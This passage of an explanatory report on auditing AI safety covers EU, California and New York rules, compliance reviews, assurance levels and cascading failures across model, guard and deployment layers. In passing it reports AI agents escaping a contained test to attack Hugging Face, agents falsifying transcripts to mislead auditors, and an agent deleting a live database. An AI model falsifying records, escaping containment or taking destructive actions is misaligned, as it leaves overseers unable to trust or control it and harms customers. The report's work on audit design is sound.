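| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, document serious incidents | Report "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Adopt and follow a safety framework | Report within 2 to 15 days, with a root cause analysis to follow | Voluntary |
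| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight and automatic event logs | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Main requirements postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Report within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

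According to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adherence to the EU code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. An auditor may therefore have to check the same safeguard against both the code and the Act.

Neither the Act's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 requires a log of which layer allowed or blocked each action. The requirement to keep event logs for high-risk systems comes closest, but the EU has postponed it. SB 53 also doesn't require a root cause analysis. Its incident reports must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

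SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's published framework enforceable, and it prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with them. This gives auditors a definite text to work from, but it also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in their frameworks.

The California law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injury from the attack on Hugging Face. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts, which might qualify. A developer may therefore need to investigate in detail to find out whether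 it has to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

### The EU Act and models under test

The AI Act exempts the research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

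The wording gives developers a reasonable defence. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and an accident hardly fits that definition. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Most of the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they might not cover a dangerous internal model at all.

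Other lawyers disagree. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the middle position that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable.

One difference could be which models took part. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties under the Act for that model, even though it ran only about 5% of the agents involved. An attack by unreleased models alone would not have this link to the market. An auditor should therefore record each model version's market status as well as its name.

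Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. It asked, for example, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

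On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would shift attention from the escape to the decisions that preceded it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The incidents happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied for a year.

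### Compliance reviews by third parties

Developers can also ask an outsider to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep risks acceptably low. A developer that promises very little can easily pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

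They describe three ways to assess compliance. The cheapest is to grade each commitment as written, which leaves vague commitments open to interpretation. The second is to turn each commitment into an objective and a list of controls that a reviewer can tick off. In their example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release. The five controls include assigning two named staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

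A company could have all five controls and still have an inaccurate safety case if everyone at those meetings overlooks the same problem. The reviewer should also test whether the objective is met, for example by checking some of the safety case's claims against recent incidents.

The third approach grades how well a company carries out a process, on a five-level scale from improvised to optimised. Companies often aim for the third level, where staff consistently follow a fully defined process. Grading suits work such as forecasting when a model will become dangerous, where a yes-or-no control would reveal little. It doesn't suit a rule that allows no exceptions, such as requiring approval for every deletion, because even a mature process can let one through without approval.

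Homewood and colleagues also sort evidence into four tiers. Applied to the storage company's rule that a person must approve every deletion, the tiers would look like this:

| Evidence | Example | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The policy and the organisation chart | The rule exists and someone is responsible for it |
| Procedural | Approval requests and written instructions | The company has a process for following the rule |
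| Operational | Interviews, and observation of people approving deletions | Whether people read what they approve |
| Technical | Gate logs, database logs and live tests | Whether any deletion ran without approval |

The "minimalist" review uses only the first tier, with one of the four largest accounting firms as the reviewer. It would be inexpensive but wouldn't reveal much, since a company can have an excellent policy that nobody follows. The "comprehensive" version adds subject experts, uses all four tiers and takes place every year.

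Even with more evidence, reviewers have an incentive to please their clients, because they want to keep large customers and may also sell them other services. Employees may not report problems because they fear retaliation or legal trouble. The company may also have legal worries, because a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help with employees' fears, but reviewers would still have an incentive to please the client that pays them.

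### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell how much to rely on an audit.

| Level | What auditors examine | Conclusion it could support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system through its API, with safety classifiers on and off, and a few internal documents | The auditors found no evidence of a particular danger | Practice may differ from the documents, and auditors accept most company statements |
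| 2, moderate | One or more systems with every safeguard removable, samples of logs, release records and interviews | The company's tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | There may be problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models and processes, with full access and continuous monitoring over several years | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | The company may have compromised the monitoring itself |
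| 4, very high | The whole company, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company complies even if it has tried hard to cheat | It may have used an entirely new method of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

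An auditor at level 1 can test the model separately from its guard, because that level includes switching classifiers off. The auditor would usually need the release records available at level 2 to find out whether a developer skipped a promised test before an update. Auditors at level 2 also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, so they could catch some cases of what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, in which a new filter threshold or tool makes an old result misleading.

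The levels mainly defend against mistakes and deception by the company, but agents that falsify their transcripts, as OpenAI's did, could mislead auditors even when the company is honest. Tamper-evident logs would help against deception by either, but only if they record what actually ran and the agents can't interfere with the software that writes them. An auditor of agents may therefore need some level 4 methods even when nobody doubts the company's honesty.

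Auditors can't always get the access a level requires. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. This would make it harder for a company to pass by withholding logs that might show a breach.

### When every company complies and the system fails

These checks become harder when different companies run different layers. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) describes a hierarchy of instructions in OpenAI's systems, where the platform's rules can override the application developer's prompt, which can override the user's preferences. Each party sees its own changes but often can't see how they interact with everyone else's.

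A second paper, Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a model writes a response to the crisis. The passing remark becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. An audit of the model alone would miss the overreaction, because the model responded sensibly to what it received. An audit of the finished chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not which component caused it.

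Both papers argue from hypothetical examples and do not measure how often such failures happen. The argument still shows a weakness in audits that check one company at a time. Suppose three companies share responsibility for the storage agent, and each has one rule to follow.

| Company | Its rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The guard blocks destructive commands unless the application marks them as authorised | The guard saw the mark and allowed the deletion |
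| Application developer | The prompt marks a command as authorised only if the customer's settings allow it | The settings allowed it, so the application added the mark |
| Deploying company | Staff may choose "always allow" only for products with a guard against destructive commands | The product had such a guard, so staff chose "always allow" |

The agent deletes the live database even though all three companies followed their rules, so separate compliance reviews would find each company compliant. The provider relied on the developer's mark, the developer on the customer's settings, and the customer on the provider's guard. Each company assumed that someone else would decide whether this particular deletion was safe.

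An auditor could find the gap before any deletion by listing what each company relies on the others to do, then checking whether those companies have promised to do it. In this case the provider never promised to block commands that carry the mark, so the customer was relying on protection it didn't have. The auditor should then run a deletion through the assembled system with the customer's actual settings, and change one setting at a time to find which ones disable the guard.

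Auditors can rarely test every combination of settings. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and changing the model or the prompt adds more. A provider could reduce this number by limiting what others may override, for example by letting a developer make the guard stricter but not switch it off for irreversible actions. The auditor would then have far fewer combinations to test, but the product would be less useful to customers with a legitimate need for unattended deletions.

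The PocketOS deletion was similar in that PocketOS's founder expected more protection than Railway had designed its API to give. The public accounts don't show whether each company met its obligations.

### Whole systems or separate layers

These cases seem to favour judging only the whole system. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies the context. A phishing email can look like any other email because the harmful part is on the page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The essay therefore recommends putting most defences outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail.

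The storage agent's guard has the same difficulty if it reads only the deletion command. On this view, an auditor should test the complete system, with its real tools and settings, and measure how often it lets harm through and how often it blocks legitimate work. A weak model could pass if the surrounding layers made up for it.

The essay is mainly about misuse and acknowledges that its argument is weaker for accidents and other failures. It also makes exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which models should refuse to produce.

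One argument for setting separate standards for each layer is that the other layers may be missing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In Anthropic's incidents there was no theft, but the model's training was similarly almost the only protection left. Missing context only partly explains those incidents, since Mythos 5 was able to recognise signs of a real system. An auditor who accepts this argument would test each layer with the others turned off and hold it to its own limit.

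Neither test can replace the other. Suppose the whole system may miss at most 2% of forbidden deletions, and each layer at most 20%.

| Stack | Layer miss rates | Joint miss rate | Whole-system test | Layer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gate, weak model | 2% and 60% | At most 2% | Pass | Fail |
| Two fair layers that miss the same cases | 15% and 15% | 15% | Fail | Pass |

If a customer switches off the gate in the first stack, the miss rate rises to 60%. The second stack would pass two separate inspections and still let through more than seven times the permitted share of deletions.

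However, requiring each layer to stop nearly everything alone will probably make each one block more legitimate work, and the false alarms add up across the stack. Some layers also can't work alone. A monitor that raises an alarm stops nothing unless an engineer responds, so it would make no sense to set a standard for what it stops by itself.

For stacks of three or more layers, an auditor could test the whole system with each layer switched off in turn. Electricity grid operators plan in a similar way, so that the loss of any one major component doesn't cause a blackout. The system would have to meet a strict limit with every layer running and a looser one with any single layer missing. A specialised layer could then be weak on its own, as long as the other layers made up for its weaknesses.

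A layer still needs its own limits if it could end up as the only safeguard in place. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's own refusals need limits, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the guard. If a model is tested with its usual safeguards off, the network isolation needs them, whatever the developer believes about the model's behaviour. An auditor can identify these layers by listing every setting in which the company or its customers will run the model, including internal tests, and noting which safeguards remain in each.
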